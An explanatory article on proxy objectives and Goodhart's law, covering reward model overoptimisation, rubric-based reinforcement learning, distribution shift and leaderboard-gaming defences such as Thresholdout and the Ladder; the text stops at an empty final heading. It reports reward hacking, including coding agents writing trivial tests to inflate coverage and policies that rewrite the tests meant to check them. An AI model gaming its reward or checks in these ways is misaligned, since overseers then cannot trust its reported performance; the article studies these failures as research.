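# Fixed and changing proxy objectives under distribution shift and adaptive adversaries

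## What are a proxy objective, a distribution shift and an adaptive adversary?

A proxy objective is a measurable quantity that people reward or optimise in place of a goal they cannot measure directly. For example, a school may want students to know a syllabus of two hundred topics but mark them on an exam that covers ten. While students study the whole syllabus, the mark tracks their knowledge fairly well. But if the school sets the same ten questions every year, students can game the exam by learning only those ten answers, which raises their marks without a matching gain in knowledge. The repeated exam is a fixed target, which the school could turn into a changing target by varying the questions while students prepare. Researchers in economics, computer security and AI have all asked when changing the target makes gaming harder and when it only adds work.

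The usual example of a proxy objective in AI is the reward model, which scores another system's outputs as a stand-in for human judgement. Reward models are used in reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a training method that *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026) describes in three stages. Developers first train a language model to imitate good answers written by people. Then people compare pairs of answers. In one pair about who is president of South Africa, the first answer names Jacob Zuma, while the second names Cyril Ramaphosa and adds that political positions can change. The human judge preferred the second. The reward model learns from many such choices to give each answer a score r. The usual assumption is that a person prefers answer A to answer B with probability 1/(1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B))), which is 50% when the scores are equal and about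 88% when A scores two points higher.

In the last stage, an algorithm adjusts the language model so that its answers get higher scores from the reward model. The model being trained is called the policy, a rule that gives each possible output a probability for a given input. Because the reward model only estimates what people like, training usually includes a penalty for moving away from the starting policy. Reward hacking occurs when training finds answers that score well but that people would not rate highly, such as long, repetitive ones.

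Some developers replace the human judges with an AI judge, or with an automatic checker such as a set of software tests. Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026) argue in *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* that this changes the proxy but still leaves a gap between it and the true objective. For example, a checker that looks only at the final answer gives the same score to a valid proof and to a lucky guess with invented reasoning. To find out whether a rising score reflects real improvement, researchers need a reference measure, which is more expensive and more trusted, and which they keep out of training. It is still a proxy, but a better one. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026), one grader supplied the training reward, while a panel of three stronger models scored the same answers and counted a criterion as met only when all three agreed. The panel agreed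 with human experts about as well as such experts agree with one another.

### Goodhart's law and its four varieties

Writing about British monetary policy in 1975, the economist Charles Goodhart observed that a regularity in past data "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it for control purposes". Later writers on audit and accountability gave Goodhart's law its popular form, in which a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. Neither wording explains how the collapse happens or limits the law to static objectives, though some people have since claimed that it applies only to them. The AI alignment researcher Scott Garrabrant proposed four mechanisms for the collapse in an online essay, and *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) made them more exact. In the paper's set-up, a regulator cares about a goal G but can see only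 a metric M, and keeps whatever scores above some threshold on M.

Noise alone is enough to cause regressional Goodhart. If M is G plus random error, selecting people with the highest M selects for luck as well as G. For example, if knowledge and luck are independent and follow bell curves of equal width, a student who scores twenty points above average on an exam is expected to be only ten points above average in knowledge. Every inexact measure has this problem. A second exam with fresh questions will show how much of the first result was luck, but it cannot prevent luck from affecting that result.

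Extremal Goodhart occurs when selecting on a proxy leads to a region where the proxy's earlier relationship to the goal no longer holds. Manheim and Garrabrant give the example of a wind gauge that reads too low in winds stronger than it was designed to measure, so its readings there no longer have the same relationship to storm damage.

In causal Goodhart, the regulator's intervention breaks the link between the proxy and the goal. For example, a teacher who drills general test-taking skill may raise students' marks on two tests at once, but a student's mark on one test will then probably predict their mark on the other less well.

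Adversarial Goodhart requires another agent with different aims. The usual example is a story from colonial India, possibly untrue, in which the authorities paid a bounty for dead cobras and people began to breed cobras.

*Cheap Reward Hacking Detection* (2026) gives more recent examples from coding agents. An agent told to maximise test coverage may write trivial tests that run every line but check none of the logic, which is an extremal failure. Telling an agent to add unit tests can lead to a causal failure, because tests are normally a symptom of careful development and the agent can write them without developing carefully. The paper defines regressional failure as a correlation that weakens under heavy optimisation. This is a stronger condition than Manheim and Garrabrant's, which requires only selection on a noisy measure.

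The varieties overlap in practice, because an agent with different aims can do damage through any of the other three mechanisms, by seeking out extreme cases, exploiting noise or altering the metric directly.

### Three sources of distribution shift

Distribution shift is a difference between the cases someone used to build a proxy and the cases they apply it to. Sometimes it happens because the world changes. For example, a hospital may use a model to predict which patients will return soon after discharge. In *When Predictions Shape Reality*, Fybish and Susnjak (2026) note that an ageing population will change the patients such a model is used on. The patients would be older even if the hospital had never used a model.

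Optimisation causes a different kind of distribution shift. A reward model learns from answers that an early policy produced. Training then changes the policy, which begins to produce answers that were rare or absent in that data, so the reward model has little basis for scoring them. Liu and colleagues stress that accuracy on the old answers is no guarantee of accuracy on the new ones. This shift requires no change in the world and no reaction from anyone outside the training run. Because of it, a reward model can do well on held-out human comparisons and still be a poor optimisation target.

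The third source is people's response to the rule. In another of Fybish and Susnjak's examples, a patient who knows that "high-risk" cases get extra follow-up care might exaggerate symptoms at the discharge interview. People can also respond without trying to game the rule. *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026) gives the example of a forecast of the fastest driving route, which becomes wrong when many drivers follow it and congest the road.

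Real cases mix these sources. Lee and Zrnic (2026), in *Partially Performative Prediction*, model the mixture of outside change and response to the model with one equation:

D_t(θ) = (1 − α_t) D(θ) + α_t P_t

Here θ is the model in use, D(θ) is the distribution of cases that arise in response to it, P_t is the distribution of cases that outside events produce at time t, and α_t is the weight of P_t, between 0 and 1. With α_t at 0.25, a quarter of the hospital's new cases come from a distribution that would be the same under any model, and the rest come from one that depends on the model the hospital chose. Outside drift makes the best model harder to track, while people's responses can make it harder to find in the first place. Lee and Zrnic prove that refitting on the newest data keeps up with slow drift if people's responses do not change too sharply when the model changes. Refitting does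 not work well when the outside changes are rapid and unpredictable.

### Fixed and adaptive adversaries

Some people who respond to a rule try to beat it, and what they can do depends on what they see before they move. Since a 1990 paper by Ben-David and colleagues, computer scientists have distinguished two kinds of adversary. An oblivious adversary knows the rule in full but must choose every move before the game starts. An adaptive adversary chooses each move after seeing how the system responded to the earlier ones.

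*Oblivious Probabilistic Outcome Logic* (Chen, Zilberstein and colleagues, 2026) uses a small example to show how much it matters whether an adversary can see an algorithm's random choices. A computer has two pages of memory and can hold one of them in its fast cache. Each round the adversary requests a page. If the page is not in the cache, the request is a miss, and the computer chooses at random which page to hold next. The adversary knows this algorithm. If it also sees each random choice, it can always request the other page and force a miss every round. If it has to fix its list of requests beforehand, the probability of a miss in all n rounds is 1/2^n, which is about one in a thousand for ten rounds.

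Hidden randomness can also leak through its effects when it changes how many steps follow. In another of Chen and colleagues' examples, the program flips a coin and, on one outcome, takes an extra instruction from the adversary's list before a later step. The list never changes, but the coin determines which entry the later step reads, so the adversary can choose a list that makes that step match the coin every time.

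Security researchers often use "adaptive" a little differently. *Tokenizer Tokens Tell Training Tales* (2026) tests defences against attackers who try to infer what was in a training set. In that paper, a static evaluation tests whether a fixed attack still works once the defence is in place, while an adaptive evaluation lets the attacker know about the defence and change the attack. Ben-David's adaptive adversary learns during play, whereas this attacker might learn about the defence from a description without seeing any answers.

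### Is an optimiser an adversary?

John_Maxwell (2019), in *The Goodhart Game*, a post on the forum LessWrong, gives a reason to distinguish a policy in training from an adversary probing the reward model. An adversary looks for inputs on which the system does badly, whereas in Goodhart's law the system chooses an input to maximise something and may happen to misjudge it. He argues that the two situations share little more than the fact that every imperfect model has errors, and perhaps that both kinds of search lead away from familiar cases. He also calculates how little an attacker needs. Suppose a model is 99% accurate and the attacker's own model is 99.9% accurate, with unrelated errors. When the two disagree, the first model is wrong about ten times out of eleven, so the attacker need only look for disagreements.

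Hendrycks, Carlini and colleagues (2021) take the opposite view in *Unsolved Problems in ML Safety*. They argue that if one neural network defines a score and another has to maximise it, the second has an incentive to find and exploit any error in the first, much as an attacker would. They conclude that learned reward functions need the same robustness as systems under attack. In one of their examples, a program trained to play a boat-racing game earned a high score by going the wrong way, catching fire and ramming other boats.

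A policy in training fits the behavioural half of the definition of an adaptive adversary, because its next outputs depend on how the reward model scored its earlier ones. It can find the reward model's errors without any hostile intent. But it reaches only errors that raise its score, while an attacker may look for errors of any kind and may hold back a working exploit until it is most valuable. The designer can also limit the policy in ways that are impossible with an outside attacker, by stopping training early, penalising large departures from the starting policy, or letting the system decline to act when every option looks doubtful.

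The distinction may be less clear for capable models than it was in 2019. Wang and colleagues describe policies that learn to treat the evaluator as separate from the task, and others that rewrite the tests meant to check them.

### Three ways to change a target

A designer can change a target by drawing it at random, refreshing it on a schedule, or updating it after noticing that someone has gamed it. With random draws, the rule can stay public and constant. The school announces that it will pick ten questions from a bank of two hundred, and keeps only the pick secret. The protection lasts as long as students must commit to their preparation before they learn the draw, as in the cache example. It also depends on the size of the bank, because students can learn every question in a bank of twelve.

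Scheduled refreshes replace the questions at set times, say every June. Whatever students have learned about the old paper then stops being useful, but the exam is a fixed target between refreshes. Computer security engineers call this approach moving-target defence, and *Toward Proactive, Adaptive Defense* (2019) describes the trade-off in choosing the interval. If it is too long, an attacker has time to scan the system and break in. If it is too short, the defender spends resources on changes when nobody is attacking and interrupts service to ordinary users. A changing exam can also be predictable. If a school alternates between two papers, every student knows which one is coming. *A Survey of Moving Target Defenses for Network Security* (2019) recommends random movement because an attacker can learn a deterministic pattern over time.

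Updates in response to gaming happen only after a sign of trouble, such as a sudden jump in marks on one question. This avoids needless changes, but somebody has to detect the gaming first, and by then some of it has already succeeded. Security engineers therefore sometimes design a system to change when it detects an attack, and to change anyway after a set time in case it has missed one.

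## Why does optimising a fixed proxy lead away from the goal?

A simple model of a proxy is M = G + e, where M is the measured score, G is the goal and e is the error. Optimising the proxy means choosing options with a high M. How much of a high M comes from G depends on how often very large errors occur and whether the errors are related to the goal.

### Errors that follow a bell curve

In the mildest case, G and e are independent and normally distributed with an average of zero. The expected goal of an option that scores m is then

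E[G | M = m] = m · Var(G) / (Var(G) + Var(e))

With equal variances, the share that comes from the goal is one half, as in the earlier exam example, and selecting harder still improves the goal. Suppose knowledge and luck each have a standard deviation of 1. The top scorer among 100 students then has an expected knowledge of about 1.8, and the top scorer among 1,000 has about 2.3. A school that could see knowledge directly would find a student at 3.2 among the 1,000, so luck makes its selection worse, but students with higher scores still know more on average.

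The scores do become less informative near the top. El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, prove that the correlation between M and G among the top scorers shrinks to zero as the group gets smaller, though it does so extremely slowly. Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, drop the assumption that G and e are independent. If the two are jointly normal with covariance c, the share of the score that comes from the goal is

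(Var(G) + c) / (Var(G) + Var(e) + 2c)

This case is called "benign" when G varies more than e, because the goal then keeps rising even as the correlation fades. Otherwise, the goal can fall. For example, if Var(G) is 1, Var(e) is 4 and c is −1.5, the formula gives −0.25, so each extra point of M comes with 0.25 points less G. The errors here are larger than the real differences between options, and they tend to favour the worse options.

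### Errors with heavy tails

Selecting more strictly on a proxy can give worse results when the proxy has rare but very large errors, even if those errors are unrelated to the goal. Suppose a million students sit an exam on which knowledge and luck each have a standard deviation of ten points, but a clerical mistake adds 100 points to one score in 10,000. If a school admits everyone who scores more than 40 points above average, it gets about 2,400 students, whose knowledge is on average about 21 points above the mean. If it raises the cutoff to 60 points, it admits about 110 students, roughly 100 of them because of the clerical mistake, and the average knowledge of the whole group is only about three points above the mean.

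In this example all the big mistakes are the same size, so a bar well above 100 points would work again. Heavy-tailed errors have no maximum size, and the chance that one exceeds x shrinks more slowly than any exponential e^(−tx), so larger errors remain fairly common however high the school sets the bar.

The effect on selection depends on how much more likely a better option is to clear the bar than a worse one. The table gives the chance for an option with G = 1 divided by the chance for an option with G = 0.

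| Chance that the error exceeds x | Bar at 3 | Bar at 5 | Bar at 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal, variance 1 | 17 | 110 | about 15,000 |
| Exponential, e^(−x) | 2.7 | 2.7 | 2.7 |
| Power law, 1/x³ | 3.4 | 2.0 | 1.4 |

With normal errors, raising the bar increases the better option's advantage. With exponential errors, the advantage stays the same. With power-law errors, the advantage disappears as the bar rises, because one point of G makes hardly any difference to an option that needs an enormous error to pass.

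El-Mhamdi and Hoang work out the effect on the goal when G is spread evenly between 0 and 1 and e is independent of it. With exponential errors, the expected goal rises to a plateau as selection becomes stricter. With power-law errors, it rises and then falls back to the average of all the options, and the correlation between goal and score among the top scorers becomes negative. An option with a low G needs a larger error to pass the threshold, and a power-law error that exceeds some level tends to exceed it by an amount proportional to that level. The worst options that pass therefore tend to have the highest scores.

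As a rough guide for such cases, El-Mhamdi and Hoang calculate that if M and G have a correlation of 0.99, selecting fewer than the top 14% can be counterproductive. Selecting the top 1% safely would require a correlation of 0.99995. These figures depend heavily on the distribution of the goal. When they gave the goal a power-law distribution too, with a thinner tail than the error's, selection became harmful only at about the top one in four million.

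In *Catastrophic Goodhart*, Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) prove a more general version. They assume that the error e is independent of the goal G and heavy-tailed (in a slightly stronger sense than the one above), and that G has a finite average and a sufficiently lighter tail. The expected value of G at extreme scores then returns to its ordinary average. Conversely, they prove that if e is independent of G and has a tail thinner than any exponential, and G has no upper limit, selecting harder raises the expected value of G without limit.

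Selection cannot push the expected goal below the average if the error is independent of the goal, but it can if the two are dependent. Majka and El-Mhamdi construct a case in which G is never negative and heavy-tailed errors occur mostly where G is close to zero. Among options that score above m, the expected goal shrinks in proportion to 1/m^(b−1), where a larger b means a thinner tail. With b = 3, doubling m cuts the expected goal to a quarter. The goal falls faster when the tail is thinner because a large error is then even stronger evidence of a low G. El-Mhamdi and Hoang give an example in which the error averages zero and has the same variance at every level of G, yet the expected goal falls without limit because the error's tail is heaviest where the goal is worst. Both examples are purpose-built, so they prove that such a collapse is possible but give little evidence of how common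 it is.

### The rise and fall in reward models

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured how performance on the goal changes as a language model optimises a fixed reward model. Asking people to judge the answers at every stage would have cost too much, so they used a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of human judges. Given a pair of answers, this model always labelled the one it scored higher as better. They trained smaller reward models, with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters, on these labels to serve as proxies. They then optimised a language model against a proxy and used the gold model to measure its performance on the goal. This set-up makes performance on the goal exactly measurable, but leaves out any gap between human judgements and what people really want.

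They optimised in two ways. In best-of-n sampling, the policy writes n answers and the proxy picks the one with the highest score. In reinforcement learning, training changes the policy itself. To measure how far either method had moved from the starting policy, they used the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence:

KL = Σ P(x) · log(P(x)/Q(x))

Here P(x) is the probability that the new policy gives answer x, Q(x) is the probability that the starting policy does, and log is the natural logarithm. The KL divergence is zero if the policies are identical. If the new policy gives some answers twice as often and never gives the others, the divergence is log 2, or about 0.69. For best-of-n sampling it is log n − (n − 1)/n, which is about 5.9 when n is 1,000.

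With d as the square root of the KL divergence, two curves fitted the gold reward R:

Best-of-n sampling: R(d) = d(a − b·d)

Reinforcement learning: R(d) = d(a − b·log d)

The constants a and b differ between the methods. Each curve peaks where its slope is zero. For best-of-n, the slope is a − 2b·d, so the gain peaks at d = a/(2b) and falls back to zero at twice that distance. For reinforcement learning, the slope is a − b − b·log d, so the gain peaks at d = e^(a/b − 1) and falls back to zero at about 2.7 times that distance.

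Suppose, with made-up values, that a = 1 and b = 0.25 for best-of-n. The gold reward then peaks at 1 when d = 2, a KL divergence of 4, which corresponds to choosing from about 150 answers. It falls to 0.95 with 1,000 answers and to 0.66 with 60,000, although the proxy score of the chosen answer keeps rising. Gao and colleagues proposed their best-of-n curve after seeing results up to n = 1,000, and it then correctly predicted the results up to 60,000. The reinforcement learning curve is less reliable close to the starting policy, where its slope is infinite.

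Independent, normally distributed noise would make the gold reward rise more slowly than the proxy but never fall, so it cannot explain these results. Gao and colleagues attribute the fall mainly to extremal Goodhart. For instance, if longer answers were always better in the training data, a reward model may learn to prefer length, and the policy then produces answers so long that the rule no longer holds. Larger reward models had a smaller b, so the gold reward fell less steeply. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) reports that the reinforcement learning curve also fits methods that train the policy directly on human preferences, without a separate reward model.

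Heavy tails could also produce a fall, so Kwa and colleagues looked for them in two open reward models. The scores of 16,000 answers from a chat model roughly followed a bell curve. They also searched for word sequences with extreme scores and found none high enough to matter. This suggests that the errors are light-tailed too, though the search covered only a tiny part of the possible sequences. They therefore think the fall that Gao's team found came from dependence between the error and the goal, meaning that answers that exploit the reward model's mistakes also tend to be worse.

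### How a path can turn away from the goal

*Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (Karwowski, Hayman and colleagues, 2024) offers a geometric explanation that needs no random error. It represents each policy as a point that records how often the policy takes each action in each situation. The possible policies fill a shape with flat sides, and each reward function is a direction in the same space. If the angle between the proxy's direction and the goal's is less than 90 degrees, moving in the proxy's direction at first raises both rewards. But when the path reaches a side of the shape, it has to bend, and the new direction may lower the goal's reward while still raising the proxy's.

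A walker might want to get as far north as possible but follow a proxy that rewards distance to the east-north-east. In an open field, every step east-north-east also takes the walker some distance north. Then the walker reaches a fence that runs from north-west to south-east. The proxy now rises fastest along the fence to the south-east, so following it takes the walker south, away from the goal.

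Karwowski and colleagues trained policies in small simulated worlds, such as grids and random mazes of states, using proxies at various angles to the true reward. In 19.3% of the experiments, the true reward rose and then fell as optimisation increased. This did not happen in the rest, so optimising a fixed, imperfect proxy does not always make the true reward fall.

The same geometry gives a rule for stopping early if the designer has an upper limit θ on the angle between the proxy and the goal. Training should stop when the proxy's gain per unit of distance, as a fraction of the greatest possible gain, drops below sin θ. For the walker, the angle is 67.5 degrees and sin θ is 0.92. The fraction is 1 in the open field, so the walker continues, but it drops to 0.38 along the fence, so the walker stops before moving away from the goal.

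If θ is an upper limit, the rule provably prevents a fall in the true reward, and it did so in all the experiments. But it stops whenever going further would begin to lead away from some possible goal within that angle, even if it would not lead away from the actual goal. If the fence had run from south to north, the walker could have followed it straight to the goal, but the fraction would still have been 0.38 and the rule would have stopped them. In the experiments, stopping early lost between 10% and 44% of the reward on average, depending on the type and size of the world. If the designer's θ is too small, the guarantee no longer holds. To estimate θ, the designer needs some knowledge of the true reward, for example from expert judgements.

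### Fixed rubrics

Developers now often train models on open-ended tasks with a rubric, a list of criteria that an AI grader marks as met or unmet. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* compares a weak grader, GPT-4o-mini, with a stronger one, GPT-OSS-120B, while keeping the rubrics fixed. Every 25 training steps, the study measured the share of newly credited criteria that all three models on a reference panel rejected. With the weak grader, that share rose from 39% to 65% on medical questions and from 63% to 75% on science questions. With the strong grader, it stayed between 15% and 28%, with no upward trend.

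The policy trained with the weak grader also got worse on HealthBench, a separate set of medical conversations with rubrics written by doctors. Its score peaked at step 200 and had lost a quarter of its gain by step 450. The policy trained with the strong grader was still improving when training ended, so a better fixed proxy prevented the decline on this test, at least for the length of the run.

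But the rubric is itself a proxy, and a good grader cannot correct for what the rubric leaves out. When the panel compared medical answers using the rubric, it preferred the policy trained with the strong grader to the untrained one on 86% of prompts, but it preferred the untrained policy on 78% when it judged overall quality without the rubric. Training had made the answers more complete, but also less accurate, less relevant and much less concise. About 90% of the rubrics' weight rewarded an answer for containing something, and less than 9% concerned mistakes or unwanted content. The researchers ran each configuration only once, and all the judges were AI models, which may overlook the same problems.

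The weak grader's score was highest at or near the end of training, long after the panel's score had peaked, so it did not reveal the decline in the panel's score. One remedy is to check the policy regularly against a reference measure, as *Rubric Dropout* (2026) does with a stronger judge every 20 training steps. Another remedy does not need a panel. The policy writes answers with access to the rubric, and the researchers measure how probable those answers would be without it. As the policy learns the rubric, the gap between the two probabilities narrows. In all four main runs, the gap was narrowest within 100 steps of the peak in the panel's score, so it could be used to decide when to stop training.

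### Staying close to the starting policy

The usual penalty for moving away from the starting policy is a multiple of the KL divergence, subtracted from the reward. In the experiments of Gao and colleagues, this penalty had much the same effect as stopping training early. It kept the policy from moving as far past the point where the gold reward starts to fall, but at any given distance the gold reward was about the same with or without it. They warn that this result may depend on the training settings.

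How far a policy can safely go depends on how much the reward model has learned. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, repeated the synthetic set-up with a gold model of 70 billion parameters and newer proxies of up to 4 billion. In their theory, the best achievable gain grows roughly as

√min(log C, K)

where C is the number of comparisons used to train the proxy and K is the KL divergence allowed. Once K exceeds about log C, moving further brings no more real benefit and risks over-optimisation. The theory treats the true rewards of different answers as independent draws from a bell curve. In the experiments, the peak gold reward followed the predicted dependence on C closely as the number of comparisons rose from 600 to 300,000. Extra data helps only slowly, since that 500-fold increase raises √(log C) by only about 40%.

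If the reward model's errors are heavy-tailed, keeping the new policy close to the starting policy may not help at all. Suppose these errors give the starting policy's answers a 1/x² chance of scoring above x. Scores above 1,000 then occur once in a million answers. A new policy that gives such answers 1% of the time gains at least about ten points of average reward, with a KL divergence of 0.08. If it instead gives answers that score above a million once in 100,000 times, it gains the same ten points with a KL divergence of about 0.00015. Kwa and colleagues prove that with a heavy-tailed reward, some policy achieves an arbitrarily high average reward at an arbitrarily small KL divergence. If the true quality is light-tailed, such a policy is hardly better than the original. The theorem does not show that training will find such a policy, and none exists if the reward has a fixed maximum.

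### Averaging several reward models

Designers can also train several reward models and combine their scores. In *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023) trained five on the same data with different random starting conditions, and tried three ways of combining their scores: taking the average, taking the lowest, and subtracting a penalty for disagreement from the average. Suppose the five models give one answer scores of 9, 2, 2, 2 and 2, and all give another answer 3. The first answer has the higher average, 3.4 against 3, because one model overrates it. The second ranks higher under the lowest score, or under a large enough penalty for disagreement.

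The experiments showed the same difference. When the researchers mislabelled a quarter of the training comparisons to imitate human disagreement, best-of-n sampling against the plain average still led to a fall in the gold reward, but sampling with either of the more cautious methods did not. In reinforcement learning, the cautious methods reduced the fall, and adding a small KL penalty prevented it without notably reducing performance. With a single reward model, preventing the fall required a penalty 20 times as large, which reduced performance considerably.

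These methods depend on the reward models making different mistakes. If their errors are independent and equally large, averaging n models divides the typical error by √n, though El-Mhamdi and Hoang point out that the average's error is still as heavy-tailed as that of the worst model. Averaging does not reduce errors that the models share. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes an AI judge's score as true quality plus noise plus biases, such as a preference for long answers. Averaging reduces the noise, but if every judge prefers long answers, they don't disagree, so there is nothing to penalise, and even the lowest score is too high.

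The rubric experiments suggest that such shared errors are common. The weak grader wrongly credited about seven times as many criteria as the strong one, but both made the same kinds of mistake in nearly the same proportions. Both often accepted answers that met only one part of a two-part criterion or merely mentioned the right topic.

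## What can an adversary learn from a target that keeps answering?

A proxy can be accurate at first and become less accurate through use, because every score a fixed test returns reveals something about its hidden contents. For example, on Kaggle, a website that hosts machine learning competitions, organisers publish test cases but keep the correct labels secret. Contestants submit predicted labels, and a public leaderboard shows each team's best score. The test set stays the same throughout, so contestants can use earlier scores to choose later submissions.

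### Raising a score by guessing

Suppose a test has n = 10,000 hidden yes/no labels, and a contestant who knows nothing about the subject submits k = 400 lists of random guesses. Each list gets about 5,000 labels right, give or take 50, so nearly all of them score between 49% and 51%. The contestant then reverses every answer in the lists that scored below half. All 400 lists are now at least slightly better than chance, with an average score of about 50.4%. Finally, the contestant takes a majority vote of the lists on each label and submits the result. Its expected score is about

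Φ(√(2k/(πn)))

where Φ(x) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below x. Here that is Φ(0.16), or about 56%, whereas the best single list of random guesses would reach only about 51.5%.

The vote combines 400 lists, each barely better than a coin toss on any given label. Because the lists' mistakes are almost unrelated, the majority is right more often than any one list. With 1,600 lists the score would be about 62.5%. On a fresh test the combined answer falls back to 50%, because it contains only information about the old labels.

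Blum and Hardt (2015), in *The Ladder*, describe a slightly simpler attack, which discards the lists that score below half instead of reversing them. They prove that the gain grows at least in proportion to √(k/n), even if the organisers round scores to the nearest 1/√n. That is one percentage point in this example, whereas Kaggle rounded to five decimal places. The contestant does not need to know which cases count towards the leaderboard. In a simulation with 12,000 labels, of which 4,000 counted, the combined answer did well on those 4,000 and no better than chance on the other 8,000.

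### Questions fixed in advance and questions chosen later

The 400 random lists do no harm by themselves. If a contestant fixes all k submissions before seeing any scores, the chance that at least one score is wrong by more than ε is at most

2k · e^(−2ε²n)

A score is "wrong" here if it differs from the score the same method would get on an unlimited supply of fresh cases. With 10,000 labels and 400 submissions, there is a 95% chance that every score is within 2.2 points of its true value. With a million submissions, the margin is still only 3.0 points. The majority vote is the 401st submission and the only one that depends on earlier scores. Its score is about six points too high, so one adaptive step is enough to break the guarantee.

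*Preserving Statistical Validity in Adaptive Data Analysis* (Dwork, Feldman and colleagues, 2014) studies the general problem of answering an analyst's m questions about a population from a random sample. A question might be how accurate a certain model would be on that population. The table gives the sample size needed to answer the questions with a fixed level of accuracy, leaving out minor factors.

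| Questions | Answers | Sample size grows with |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed in advance | Exact sample averages | log m |
| Chosen after seeing answers | Exact sample averages | m |
| Chosen after seeing answers | Sample averages plus random noise | √m |
| Chosen after seeing answers | A method too slow for most real data | a power of log m |

Adding noise therefore raises the number of safe questions from about n to about n². This follows from differential privacy, a standard for protecting personal records. A method is ε-differentially private if changing one record changes the probability of any answer by a factor of at most e^ε. Anything the analyst does with such answers, including choosing the next question, can then depend only slightly on any one record. A question chosen this way therefore has nearly the same average on the sample as in the population.

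In the leaderboard example, adding noise with a standard deviation of two points to every score would cut the voting attack's result from 56% to about 51.5%. The contestant would need 6,800 lists instead of 400 to get back to 56%. But honest contestants would receive the same noisy scores and could not tell a one-point improvement from luck.

With a sample of n records, no practical method can accurately answer much more than about n² questions in the worst case. Hardt and Ullman first proved a limit of about n³ in *Preventing False Discovery in Interactive Data Analysis is Hard* (2014), and Steinke and Ullman lowered it to about n² in *Interactive Fingerprinting Codes and the Hardness of Preventing False Discovery* (2014). Their proof uses an idea from watermarking, in which a film company marks each customer's copy differently so that it can trace a pirated copy to the customer who leaked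 it. The analyst's questions give each possible record its own pattern of values, and encryption hides the values of records outside the sample from the method, so useful answers have to depend on the records in the sample. After enough questions, the analyst can identify those records and ask a question on which the sample is misleading.

This result relies on a standard cryptographic assumption, and on data with so many attributes that a sample covers only a small part of the possible records. The analyst in the proof also already knows the true distribution, so they have nothing to learn by asking. The theorem therefore limits what a designer can guarantee against a saboteur, but it does not predict how much an ordinary contestant will overfit.

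### The reusable holdout

A designer can get more out of a holdout set by answering in detail only when necessary. Dwork, Feldman and colleagues (2015), in *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse*, propose an algorithm called Thresholdout. The analyst can use the training data freely but can reach the holdout set only through the algorithm, which handles each model as follows:

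1. It computes the model's accuracy on the training set and on the holdout set.
2. If the two differ by less than a threshold, such as four points plus a little noise, it returns the training accuracy.
3. Otherwise, it returns the holdout accuracy plus noise and deducts one from a fixed budget. Once the budget is gone, it stops answering.

If a model scores 80% on the training set and 78% on the holdout set, the analyst receives 80% and learns only that the two scores are close. If another model scores 95% and 80%, the analyst receives a figure near 80%, which uses one unit of the budget. Because most answers reveal so little, the number of questions can grow exponentially with n, the size of the holdout set, as long as fewer than roughly n² models overfit the training data.

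Dwork and colleagues tested the method on artificial data with 10,000 training records, 10,000 holdout records and 10,000 attributes unrelated to the labels. The analyst kept attributes that seemed to correlate with the label in the same direction in both sets, and combined the 500 with the strongest correlations in the training set. Analysts commonly build models this way, with no intent to cheat. On an ordinary holdout set, the finished model appeared to be over 63% accurate, when its true accuracy was 50%. With Thresholdout, the reported accuracy was correct to within about the four-point threshold. In a second experiment, 20 of the attributes carried information about the label, and the analyst still found a good model.

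The experiments used less noise than the proof requires. For 1,000 questions, a budget of ten and 95% confidence that every answer is within ten points of the truth, the theorem's formula requires a holdout set of about 17 million records. The researchers did not intend the theorem's values for direct use, so the case for the method at ordinary sample sizes depends on experiments like these.

### The Ladder

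Thresholdout requires a model's performance on the training data, but Kaggle contestants submit only a list of labels. Blum and Hardt designed the Ladder for this situation. It stores the best score a team has received. If a new submission beats that score by more than a set margin, the Ladder reports the new score, rounded to a multiple of the margin. Otherwise, it repeats the old one. With a margin of one point and a best score of 70%, the Ladder reports 70% for a submission that scores 70.6% and 71% for one that scores 71.4%.

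With a one-point margin, a team can see its score improve only about 100 times, however many submissions it makes. A short list of when the improvements happened and what the new scores were therefore contains everything the team has learned. This limits how many different submissions the team could have been led to make, and the formula for questions fixed in advance can cover all of them at once. For a suitable margin, Blum and Hardt prove that the error in the best score is at most about

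(log(kn)/n)^(1/3)

On an ordinary leaderboard, the error from the voting attack grows with √k, where k is the number of submissions, so four times as many submissions double it. Extra submissions add little on the Ladder, because if someone submits 400 random lists in turn, only six or seven on average will beat all the earlier ones and give the attacker a useful answer.

The Ladder avoids the n² limit because it keeps only the best score accurate, not the score of every submission. This seems to do honest contestants little harm. Blum and Hardt reran a Kaggle competition on photo quality, with 1,785 submissions from 200 teams, using a version of the Ladder that sets its margin by a significance test. The rankings were almost the same as Kaggle's, and the differences were not statistically significant.

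In *Climbing a shaky ladder*, Hardt (2017) adds randomness to reduce the error bound from about n^(−1/3) to about n^(−0.4), where n is the number of labels. With 10,000 labels and ignoring other factors, the bound falls from 4.6 percentage points to 2.5. Blum and Hardt prove that no method can do better than about one point.

One weakness is that a contestant with several accounts gets several sets of answers. *Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard* (2015) calculates that the number of labels needed grows in proportion to the number of accounts. Blum and Hardt suggest running one Ladder for each place in the ranking instead of one for each team, so that nobody needs to know who owns which account. *Climbing the Kaggle Leaderboard* (2017) recommends a simpler way to protect the final result, which is to rank contestants only on cases that never contributed to a reported score. Kaggle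 does this by using a separate set of labels for its final rankings, though the public leaderboard can still mislead people during the competition.

### Attacks on random samples and summaries

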